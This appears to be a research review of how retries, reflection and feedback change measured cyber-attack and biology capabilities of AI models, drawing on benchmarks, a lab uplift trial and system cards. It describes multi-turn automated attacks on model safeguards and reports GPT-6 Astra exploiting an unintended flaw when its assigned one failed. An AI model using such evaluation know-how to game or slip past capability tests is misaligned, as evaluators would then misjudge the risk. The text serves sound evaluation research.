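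Gains from retrying capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks apply directly to only part of a real attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into stages that run from gathering information to controlling the victim's computers and stealing data. An attacker can analyse a program or write malicious code on their own machine and test it repeatedly. Inside a live network, they also have to avoid detection, and a clumsy attempt may leave them no chance to retry.

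### Reflection and memory in newer agents

The model Wei and colleagues used is old and was weak at hacking even at the time. With one attempt per task, it solved an average of 2.6 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, which come from professional-level competitions, and 6.5 of the 200 university-level tasks in NYU CTF. The researchers tested plain retries on these harder sets, but tested refinement only on InterCode. Their results therefore don't show how well reflection works on tasks that an agent almost never solves from scratch, where it has the most room to help.

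Fan and colleagues tested this with four newer open models on three harder benchmarks. After a failed run, the model summarises the record, diagnoses the failure and scores its progress out of 100. It then revises the agent's strategy, its rules for using the command line, the software that filters what the agent sees and its library of techniques. Their system keeps several revised versions and drops those that made the least progress, so one wrong diagnosis doesn't necessarily spoil every later attempt. It stops when a verifier confirms success or after at most 16 runs.

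The baseline was 16 plain runs of the starting agent. The table also includes ACE, a simpler method in which an agent keeps a playbook of written lessons. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | One plain attempt | Sixteen plain attempts | ACE playbook | CyberEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | 19.3 | 25.7 | 25.2 | 38.1 |
| AutoPenBench (penetration tests) | 32.4 | 44.7 | 38.7 | 65.9 |
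| CVEBench, flaw not described | 14.9 | 16.9 | 15.6 | 30.6 |
| CVEBench, flaw described | 18.9 | 30.6 | 25.0 | 37.5 |

The structured revisions solved more tasks than 16 plain attempts for every model on every benchmark, by 13.6 percentage points on average. Both methods had the same number of runs, but the revisions used more compute because each one requires many extra calls to the model. Giving the plain attempts equal compute would probably not close the gap. Going from four plain attempts to 16 added only 1.4 points on average, so a few dozen more would be unlikely to add another 13. The advantage is less certain on the CVEBench tasks that describe the flaw, where plain attempts were still improving and the lead was only about 7 points.

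This is the best evidence that a cyber agent can gain much more from its failures than from extra tries. Not all of the gain comes from reflection in the narrow sense, because a revised agent can carry over working scripts and improved software as well as lessons, and searching among several versions helps keep attempts varied.

The results for ACE show that written lessons alone are less reliable. Its playbook is closer to the short advice in the Princeton study by Wei and colleagues. ACE solved fewer tasks than 16 plain attempts in ten of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Fan and colleagues give its budget as 16 runs in one place and four attempts in another, but it solved fewer tasks than even four plain attempts in nine of the 16 combinations.

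*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) is more optimistic about reflection. It concludes that diagnosing failures is as important as planning in long attacks, and that agents without reflection waste much of their budget repeating failed actions. But the systems it bases this on differ in many ways besides reflection. One of them, VulnBot, classifies each failure as a tool-use error or a strategy error and responds accordingly. When Fan and colleagues ran VulnBot on AutoPenBench, it solved fewer tasks with each of the four models than their minimal starting agent did in four plain attempts.

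Memory of earlier work can also fail to help. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) gave two penetration-testing agents notes on the parts of a target they had already explored. One agent used the open model Kimi K2.5 in an older scaffold, with a person typing in its commands. The other used Claude Opus 4.8 and worked by itself. The notes did not improve either agent's results on three practice machines, and they nearly tripled the Kimi agent's reasoning time per step.

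This null result supports only limited conclusions. Claude solved all three machines without the notes, so its success rate could not improve, and it never lost track of earlier findings in the way the notes were meant to prevent. Each run also started with empty notes, so the experiment did not test learning from a failed attempt. The Kimi agent's failures are more informative. In the stalled runs that Lovelace and colleagues reviewed, it already had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a plan. Recording facts does not fix that problem, although a good diagnosis might.

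The remedy may also depend on the length of the attack. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analysed 200 failed runs. Better tools and instructions resolved 68 per cent of the failures on tasks of one to three steps, but 79 per cent of the failures remained on attacks that required five to ten steps across several computers. One cause was that agents committed too early to a single line of attack and missed easier ones, a mistake that a fresh attempt or an honest review could correct.

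### Attack and defence

*Beyond Success Rate* found a difference between attack and defence that varies by model. Its attack tasks come from Cybench, and its defensive test, BOTS v1, has 31 questions in which an agent searches security records to find out how an intruder got in. The researchers capped most runs at $2.10, then calculated what each model would have scored with a cap of $0.80.

| Model | Cybench, 80 cents → full run | Gain (points) | BOTS v1, 80 cents → full run | Gain (points) |
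|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 18.8 | 91.3% → 93.9% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 10.3 | 73.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 2.6 | 74.1% → 81.0% | 6.9 |

Two of the three models gained far more on the attack tasks than on the defensive questions. GPT-5.5 gained more on the defensive questions, partly because it had already solved nearly every Cybench task within 80 cents. In a separate run, the researchers doubled DeepSeek's limit on the defensive questions to 4.20 dollars, and its score rose only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent, well within the margin of error.

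The researchers' explanation is that a defending agent often spends extra money on more searches after it has overlooked the crucial record. The defensive scores warrant some caution because the questions are old and public. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each earned at least half the points from the question text alone.

These figures measure the effect of a larger budget, which agents may or may not use for reflection. A larger budget doesn't always help with attacks either. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one unnamed model reached its token limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench tasks, yet a much larger limit brought almost no improvement. An agent that runs out of budget may have been repeating itself without making progress.

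*HIDBench* (2026) tests reflection itself on a defensive task, detecting intruders from a computer's activity records. Neither of its two reflection procedures helped consistently. When Claude and GPT-5.2 reviewed each of their answers before combining them, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more real intrusions, and a score that accounts for both errors fell. DeepSeek did better when it combined its answers first and then reviewed the result once. None of the models had a signal, such as a captured flag, to confirm that a revised answer was right.

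## Biology and other work where feedback is slow or uncertain

A cyber agent usually learns within seconds whether a flag is correct. An attempt in a biology laboratory can take days, use up materials and fail for a reason that never appears in the written record, such as a contaminated dish. Gains from self-reflection measured with instant feedback may therefore not carry over to biology. The best evidence on this comes from a trial in which models advised people doing laboratory work, and from experiments in which a model designed each round of work and people or robots performed it.

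### A randomized trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless stand-ins. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

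The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with access to models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with access modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

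The table gives the result for each task. The attempt counts are medians for the people who succeeded.

| Task | Success, internet only | Success, with models | Attempts, internet only | Attempts, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

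### Retries in the trial

Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked and consult a model at any point in a session, including after a failure. They sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. In the DNA task, they could also submit samples for sequencing every day and get results within 24 hours, showing exactly where their product differed from the target.

People made many attempts at pipetting, which an instrument can check quickly, and few at the longer tasks. The medians leave out everyone who never succeeded, so they don't show how often those people tried. Still, eight weeks probably gave people little chance to show a gain that appears only after ten attempts, as some gains in the cyber experiments did.

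Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those without, a statistically significant difference.

The trial cannot show whether advice after a failure helped reduce the number of attempts, because both groups could retry and the researchers randomized only access to the models. A model could have reduced attempts by giving better instructions at the start or by diagnosing mistakes well. A third group, allowed to consult a model only before its first attempt, would separate these two effects.

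Other results suggest that the models helped more with getting started. People with models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. In the DNA task, they requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

A model advising a novice also has only the novice's reports to work from. Forty per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. An expert might have noticed what was wrong with a dish and described it, but a beginner may not know which details matter.

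Much of the advice was wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models often quickly gave plausible but incorrect answers. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method. They report that 2026 models did better, so the trial probably understates what a current model could offer. Bad advice also makes reflection harder, because when a beginner follows faulty instructions and the experiment fails, both the beginner and the model can easily attribute the failure to poor lab technique.

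### Five rounds of work on a cloning protocol

Closed-loop experiments test a model without relying on a novice. The model proposes a procedure, someone carries it out, and the model receives the measurements before proposing the next one. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes such a loop, built with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed improvements to a routine method for copying DNA in bacteria. The study measured success by the number of bacterial colonies carrying the DNA, compared with the number from a standard commercial method.

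GPT-5 proposed 44 variants of the step that joins the DNA, eight to ten in each of five rounds. Scientists took one or two days to run each round's variants and returned the best results to the model. They used fixed prompts and gave no guidance beyond answering clarifying questions.

OpenAI reports that the final procedure was 79 times as efficient as the standard one. Most of that gain came from a single round of work on getting the DNA into the bacteria. GPT-5 proposed 13 variants, the scientists kept the best, and that step improved 36-fold. The joining step improved 2.6-fold over five rounds. Adding this iterated improvement made the total gain a little more than double what the single round achieved alone.

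Feedback may have contributed little even to the 2.6-fold improvement. In a separate test of a laboratory robot, scientists also ran the best protocol from the first round by hand and measured a 2.39-fold improvement. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that the other four rounds added little. OpenAI attributes this partly to the fixed prompts, which it says kept GPT-5 exploring new ideas when it could have been refining good ones.

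The first measurements were also unreliable. The scientists tested each variant once, and many of the top eight showed smaller effects when retested. OpenAI suspects that one family of variants was very sensitive to small differences in the bacteria and in handling. If so, a single lucky result could advance the whole family to the next round, and a model reflecting on that result would be trying to explain noise.

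The researchers controlled carefully for the chemistry by repeating the validation three times and showing that the winning variant needed both of the proteins GPT-5 had added. But they did not have GPT-5 propose 44 variants without seeing any results, the comparison that would show what it learned.

### Protein production in a robotic laboratory

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues ran a much larger loop at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose robotic laboratory customers control through software. GPT-5 designed recipes for making a fluorescent test protein outside living cells. The robots mixed the ingredients, generally left them for 20 hours, and measured how much protein each mixture had produced. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes.

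After six months, the best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 calculated from an earlier group's published results. Its yield was also 27 per cent higher. However, the conditions changed during that time.

| Step | Plates | What changed, apart from new results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Starting point, no earlier data | Baseline |
| 1 | 32 | Little | Lower cost, similar yield |
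| 2 | 64 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 3 | 48 | Internet, a computer, the earlier group's paper, more data, better DNA and cell extract | Large improvement in both |
| 4 | 62 | Little | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 5 | 128 | A new way of selecting designs | Similar cost, higher yield |

Performance improved greatly in step 3, but the team changed almost everything at once, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the earlier rounds. Steps 1 and 4 are better evidence that GPT-5 learned from results, because performance improved while little else changed. But those steps also involved thousands of further tries, and no comparison group designed recipes without the data.

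The plate readings were also an imperfect guide. Protein yield depends on how much oxygen reaches the mixture, and less reaches it in a plate's small wells than in a tube. Of the six finalists, the recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest plate yield, 0.29 grams per litre compared with 3.04 in tubes. A loop that relied on plate yields alone could have discarded it.

People did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the materials, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. When GPT-5's notes recorded very different yields from identical recipes, staff traced the problem to how the robots dispensed certain liquids and fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators and that the results cover one protein and one production system.

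People still do some of the work in more automated laboratories. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents plan experiments and coordinate the instruments. People built it, prepared its reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

### Learning from results or trying more designs

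Researchers have tested more directly whether models use experimental results at all, by withholding or scrambling the results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) randomized the results shown between rounds to five models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and several small open ones, and found that the models were insensitive to the feedback. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with newer models, which had to choose the next genes to test in a search for those with a particular effect. Every language model did worse when the researchers hid which earlier choices had succeeded. A system trained specifically to adapt to such feedback still did better than the language models.

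A model that uses experimental results may still do no better than a simpler method. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) limited the number of measurements to what a real laboratory might be able to make. Over several rounds, a language model chose what to measure and adjusted the program that ranked the candidates. Random adjustments worked about as well, with a difference in ranking quality of −0.008 on a transformed correlation scale (95 per cent interval from −0.034 to 0.018). Repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation, and a detailed diagnostic report had almost no advantage over a score alone.

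A later search found better settings for the ranking program on 32 of the 36 data sets, so improvement was possible. The study found no benefit from repeated feedback under the conditions most like those of a small laboratory, though this does not prove that such feedback is useless.

Delay also changes the comparison between reflection and plain retries. Text is billed by the token, so ten plain attempts cost about ten times as much as one. In a laboratory, the main constraint can be time, and ten experiments started on the same day finish together. If each design has a 0.1 chance of working, a batch of ten independent designs has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one success. Suppose a model instead tests one design at a time, and reflection raises the chance to 0.2 for every design after the first. At two days a round, it needs six rounds, or 12 days, to do at least as well as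 the batch does in two days.

The batch uses more materials, and a model can reflect on all ten results before designing the next batch. But when each round is slow and materials are cheap, much of the gain comes from variety within a batch, as it did in the one-shot round of the cloning work.

### Written tests without a success signal

Most tests of dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry involve no laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times, human experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, novices with language models 28 per cent, and recent models working alone 55 to 61 per cent. These questions give the model a description of the failed experiment, which in practice a novice would have to write from their own observations.

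If a model revises its answer to a troubleshooting question without being told whether the first answer was right, it gains no information about the experiment. The revision measures whether the model can find a mistake in its own reasoning, which the early self-correction studies showed models do unreliably. It doesn't measure troubleshooting over several attempts, because no lab work was done between the first answer and the second.

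Any-correct scoring is especially generous here. If a model proposes five procedures and one would work, a user without expert knowledge has to run experiments to find out which, and that could take weeks if he has the space and materials for only one at a time.

Open-ended answers also need a grader, often a second language model that marks them against a list of points written by experts. The list may omit a workable approach or include a detail that makes no difference in practice. Revised answers tend to be more complete, so they can score higher without being more likely to work. Crediting the best of several noisy scores inflates the gain further, as with the medical answers in McFadyen and colleagues' study.

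Smith and colleagues provide a rare check of a model grader against real experiments. In the first three steps, a language model acting as a senior scientist scored GPT-5's designs, and the team used the scores to choose which to run. The best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in the two steps without any scoring. This was not a controlled test, so the scores may have had some value. Even so, an evaluator should not assume that a rise in a grader's score means a better experiment.

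Software checks are more dependable but cover less. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for agents, found that models could write valid instructions for a liquid-handling robot. A separate laboratory experiment tested whether that skill carried over to real DNA assembly. In that experiment, a human assistant had to photograph the robot's work surface for the model and tell it which containers held the DNA.

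The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar gap in studies of novices. On eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, while Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in laboratory work. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain is lost between the computer and the laboratory.

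### The feedback a real user would have

An evaluator deciding which within-task gains are realistic can ask what would tell the user that an attempt had failed, and when.

| Kind of work | Success signal for a real user | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice or a proposed procedure | None, unless the user knows an expert or tries it | Days or longer | A full experiment for each candidate |
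| Robot instructions or a digital design | Software confirms that it is valid, not that it works | Seconds | Computing |
| A single measured skill, such as pipetting | Instrument reading | Minutes to hours | Instrument access and cheap materials |
| DNA assembly | Colony counts, then sequencing | One or two days, plus up to a day for sequencing | Reagents, sequencing and skilled labour |
| Protein production by robots | Measured yield, which varies with equipment | About a day per batch | Reagents, plates and a robotic laboratory |
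| Cell culture | Cell counts and survival over several rounds of growth | Days to weeks | Lost cultures and starting again |
| A complete multi-stage project | The final product works or does not | Weeks to months | Repeating earlier stages |

Gains from instant feedback carry over best to the second and third rows. For DNA assembly and protein production, the feedback is informative enough for a model to learn from, but the user may get only a handful of rounds, so a gain that appears by the second or third attempt is much more relevant than one that needs ten.

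The case in the last row is harder than anything in the trial. Hong and colleagues split the work into separate tasks, each with its own check, and supplied the laboratory and materials. Someone working alone on a complete project would have to arrange those checks. If they skipped one, a mistake in the first week might show up only as a failed product at the end. The mistake could then have happened at any of several stages, and a model would have little information to reflect on.

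## What developers and evaluators count in practice

Developers and government institutes often give a model several attempts at each task when they estimate its dangerous capabilities, but their published methods rarely let it carry notes from one attempt to the next. They have no standard number of attempts, token budget or scoring rule, and practice differs between developers and even between hazards in a single report.

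### Attempt counts up to 2025

Wei and colleagues compared their study of hacking agents with seven earlier ones. Three of the seven were official assessments of new models, and all three gave the model repeated attempts. The joint UK–US test of OpenAI's o1 also varied the length of an attempt, up to 100 rounds. None of the seven studies had the model revise its own prompt after a failure.

The table gives the number of attempts in each official assessment. The last column applies the formula for independent attempts to a hypothetical model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt.

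| Assessment | Attempts | Score of the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| o1, UK and US institutes (2024) | 10 | 40% |
| o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) | 12 | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic (2025) | 30 | 79% |

A model with the same ability would score almost twice as high with 30 attempts as with 10, so these assessments can be compared only after adjusting for the number of attempts. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran each task 16 times and used the runs to estimate the chance of success within 12 attempts. Under the pass@k formula from the first section, a task that the model solved in only one of the 16 runs counts as 0.75 of a success.

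Evaluators can run a task many times without giving the model credit for its best attempt. *Cybench*, a web page in an outside summary of Anthropic's results, covers the company's tests on the professional-level CTF benchmark of the same name. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 30 times on each task, but reported pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. The extra runs made the estimate more precise without raising it. Opus 4.5 scored 89 per cent, Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview also scored 100 per cent, over ten runs per task.

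A model that always succeeds on its first attempt has no within-task gain to measure, though it may still have reflected during that attempt. According to *Section 3*, from the same summary, Anthropic turned off Mythos Preview's usual thinking mode but gave it a "think" tool for reasoning between steps.

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now several generations old, using a shorter run and a looser definition of success. They allowed it 30 interactions per CTF task, each limited to one command, and counted a success if the flag appeared in a command, its output or the model's own text.

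This rule is even more generous than any-correct scoring, because the model did not have to submit the flag or recognise it. But the limit of 30 commands gave the model few chances to recover from a mistake. It solved 11 of 50 tasks and often got stuck trying small variations of the same idea, which reflection might correct.

Rodriguez and colleagues also propose judging a model by how much cheaper, faster or more reliable it makes a stage of an attack. An evaluator using that approach could count each retry as extra time and computing for the attacker, instead of choosing a fixed number of attempts in advance.

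### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a report in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. The tests allow different kinds of retry, and OpenAI describes some in more detail than others.

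| Test | What OpenAI scores | Feedback on success | Memory between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | Results pooled over five attempts | Not stated | Not stated |
| ExploitGym: turning known flaws into working attacks | Share of flaws exploited, by tokens used | A captured flag | Not stated |
| SRE-Bench: working out what compiled software does | Success in one attempt and within four | Not stated | None; the trials are independent |
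| Biology troubleshooting questions | Share of questions answered correctly | None described | None described |
| MLE-Bench Revised: machine-learning competitions | Rank against a reference set of solutions | A test score for each of up to three submissions | Yes, between submissions |
| Expert-supervised attack on a browser | Whether the attack worked | Experts checked the finished attack | Yes; the model adapted its earlier attack |

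OpenAI's written descriptions of these tests give no token limits in figures. They mention a cap for ExploitGym but not its size.

ExploitBench has the most generous scoring. For each of 41 flaws, a grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. If any of five attempts achieves the last of these, the model gets full credit. Otherwise, OpenAI counts every sign that appeared in at least one attempt, whereas any-correct scoring would require a single attempt to succeed. If one attempt shows six signs and another shows five, three of which are new, the model scores 9 out of 16, although no single attempt showed more than 6.

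Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI suspects that the result is inflated because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that. It recovered from failure within a single attempt, and the result would satisfy a real attacker. OpenAI does not count such recoveries in ExploitGym, where a second model checks that the attack used the intended flaw and partial progress receives no credit.

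SRE-Bench results show how much plain retries can add in an official test. The benchmark has 262 pieces of compiled software, and the model must meet six objectives to solve each one. Within four independent trials, Astra solved 99.2 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7 per cent. Their single-attempt scores were 88.0 and 55.9 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of the release.

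The extra trials therefore added 11.2 points for Astra and 12.8 for Sol, with no reflection between trials. Astra's unsolved share fell from 12 per cent to less than 1, while Sol still failed on 31 per cent. If Sol had the same chance of success on every piece of software, four trials would have brought it to about 96 per cent. Its actual score suggests that there were many pieces of software it almost never solved. Reflection could help most on these, but independent trials cannot show whether it would.

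OpenAI reports the total tokens used over all four trials, which allows a fairer comparison than the number of attempts alone. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol.

### Tests with feedback between submissions

MLE-Bench Revised, which measures whether a model could help with AI research, comes closest to counting gains from feedback. It contains 72 machine-learning problems, and the agent may submit up to three solutions to each. After a submission, it sees its score on the hidden test data and can improve its solution. This resembles the feedback condition in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments but allows at most three submissions instead of 999.

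The final score includes the effects of the feedback, the extra submissions and any reflection. OpenAI doesn't say whether it scores the agent's best submission or its last. It also runs a separate system with extra computing power to find strong solutions, but uses these only as the standard of comparison. Astra's score is the percentile rank of what it produced without that system.

Two other research tests let an agent learn from its results. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has five hours and one H100 chip to improve a small language model, and it can use intermediate test scores to plan its next experiment. In KernelGen 1P, the agent writes low-level code for OpenAI's hardware and receives tests of correctness and speed. Researchers and engineers normally work with such feedback, so it makes sense to measure agents that use it.

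The browser attack also includes work after a first result. OpenAI gave Astra web access, up to 64 subagents (agents that share the work) and the standard software for its coding agent. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that the version of the browser it worked on lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

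Counting only the first result would have left open whether Astra could attack the version people use. The experts' check helped, but an attacker could have learned the same thing by trying the attack on a copy of the public browser. Most of the improvement probably came from the further 12 hours of work and the model's knowledge of its earlier attack. OpenAI ran no comparison with a fresh start, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

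### Single answers in biology and repeated attacks on safeguards

In biology, OpenAI relies mainly on questions with known answers. It compares Astra's scores on four sets of troubleshooting questions with thresholds based on expert performance. It doesn't describe giving the model a second attempt or telling it between answers whether it was right. OpenAI expects that a novice would need repeated troubleshooting, tailored to the problem, over several steps, but the questions test parts of that process one at a time.

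OpenAI does adjust these scores for refusals. Its models sometimes refuse dangerous questions that they could answer, so it also calculates a score that counts refusals as successes. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this credits Astra with 16 answers that it never produced in full and raises its score from 63.3 to 90.0 per cent, above the threshold of 80 per cent.

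SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested an earlier version of Astra, excludes refused questions from its calculation. It reports 57.8 per cent on its virology test, compared with OpenAI's adjusted score of 63.1 per cent, which counts refusals as right. Part of the difference may come from testing different versions of the model, but the treatment of refusals also affects the score.

OpenAI has no corresponding adjustment for mistakes that a model might correct on a second attempt. This would be harder to justify than an adjustment for refusals, because a model that refuses may still know the answer, while a wrong answer is usually some evidence that it doesn't. Second attempts would also need their own expert comparison. If Astra could revise its answers after a verdict but the experts used to set the threshold could not, passing the threshold would be weaker evidence that it matches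 them.

One new biology test does release results gradually. Viruses that infect bacteria evolve alongside small loops of DNA for 30 days, and the model predicts which mutations will appear. At each checkpoint, the model receives all the observations so far. Astra scored 13.13, where lower is better, and missed the threshold of 9.40. The test measures how well a model uses accumulating data, but OpenAI does not describe any step where the model reviews its earlier predictions.

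Repeated attempts matter much more when OpenAI tests Astra's safeguards. In one test, automated attackers try to make the model give unsafe help, reading its replies and changing their strategy over several turns. For a budget of *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it resists all *n*. A model that resisted 99 per cent of independent attempts would resist all 50 in a set of 50 only 61 per cent of the time.

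In that test, OpenAI assumes that an attacker learns from failure and needs to succeed only once, but in SRE-Bench, where Astra acts as the attacker, nothing carries over from one trial to the next. OpenAI's list of cyber threats also includes repeated attempts, so the company recognises the danger even where a capability test doesn't measure it.

### Averages and single successes in outside tests

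The share of tasks a model solves at least once can be much higher than its average success rate over the same runs. The security company Irregular tested Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. According to OpenAI, Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27 per cent.

Reporting success "at least once" instead of the average adds 31 points for Astra and 33 for Sol. The higher figure matters more when an attacker can restore the target, and the average matters more when the target allows only one attempt. Publishing both shows readers how reliable the model is and what it can sometimes do.

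Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses average success for its shorter tasks. Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85 for Sol, and 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, against 94 for Sol. The two scored about the same on avoiding detection, at 52 and 51 per cent. An average is the more useful measure for evasion because an attacker who is detected may not get another attempt.

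The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports averages for its narrow cyber tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts the average pass rate on the institute's expert-level tasks at 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. For its simulated attacks on whole networks, the institute counts how many of ten attempts succeed completely.

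A claim that a model "completed" one of these networks can therefore rest on a single success in ten attempts. The number of successes is more informative but still imprecise, since three in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. Digital Watch reported two complete successes for GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, while the institute later reported three.

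### Why the UK institute keeps a low token cap

AISI has shown that agents solve more tasks with tens of millions of tokens, but it still caps one of its best-known measures at 2.5 million. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap keeps results comparable over time.

AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, using timed human attempts for more than a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It then estimates how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that rate is 80 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes with the usual cap.

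AISI gives each model the same computing budget and the same simple scaffold, so it can attribute more of the change in horizon to the model. If each new model got a larger budget, a longer horizon could come partly or entirely from the extra computing. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

The cap also makes the model fail often enough for an evaluator to find the task length at which its success rate falls to 80 per cent. AISI reports that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The longest task in its set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

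Even with the cap, the test has nearly reached this limit. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. The results therefore give only a vague upper bound on the two models' horizons.

AISI acknowledges that the token cap and the simple scaffold understate what models can do. The understatement has probably grown, because recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens. A trend measured under a fixed cap may therefore miss part of the growth in what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

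The institute can use the capped result to compare models, and its network simulations, which have far larger budgets, to estimate what an attacker could do. Evaluators could treat reflection the same way, keeping a simple test to track the trend and adding a note-writing loop in a separate run. If they added the loop under the 2.5-million-token cap, the notes would take up tokens that the agent could have used on the task.

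### METR's elicitation study

METR's example protocol for evaluations suggests leaving a safety margin for improvements that someone might make to a model after the test. The developer might make them before its next evaluation, or an outsider might make them using stolen weights. METR compared scaffolds in its 2024 study to get a rough idea of how large that margin should be.

OpenAI's further training of GPT-4, described in the first section, raised its score by about as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's scaffolding then added 8 points, but this could be chance, since the scores before and after each had a margin of error of 6 points.

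Both figures are rough estimates of what elicitation can add. METR spent only a day or two adapting its prompts to the raw model, so the first gain may be too large. The second gain may be too small because METR lacked the model's weights and could train it only through OpenAI's public service. METR also selected tasks of moderate difficulty, where differences between agents tend to be larger.

More scaffolding did not always help. Two public agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. An evaluator who adds a reflection loop should check on practice tasks that it improves results, since a badly designed loop could make the model look less capable than it is.

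The 8-point gain does not measure the effect of reflection between attempts. METR notes that methods such as Reflexion depend on an agent making several submissions and receiving feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow. The agents did have plenty of room to correct themselves before submitting. Each run had 500,000 tokens, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need, and success had levelled off by that point.

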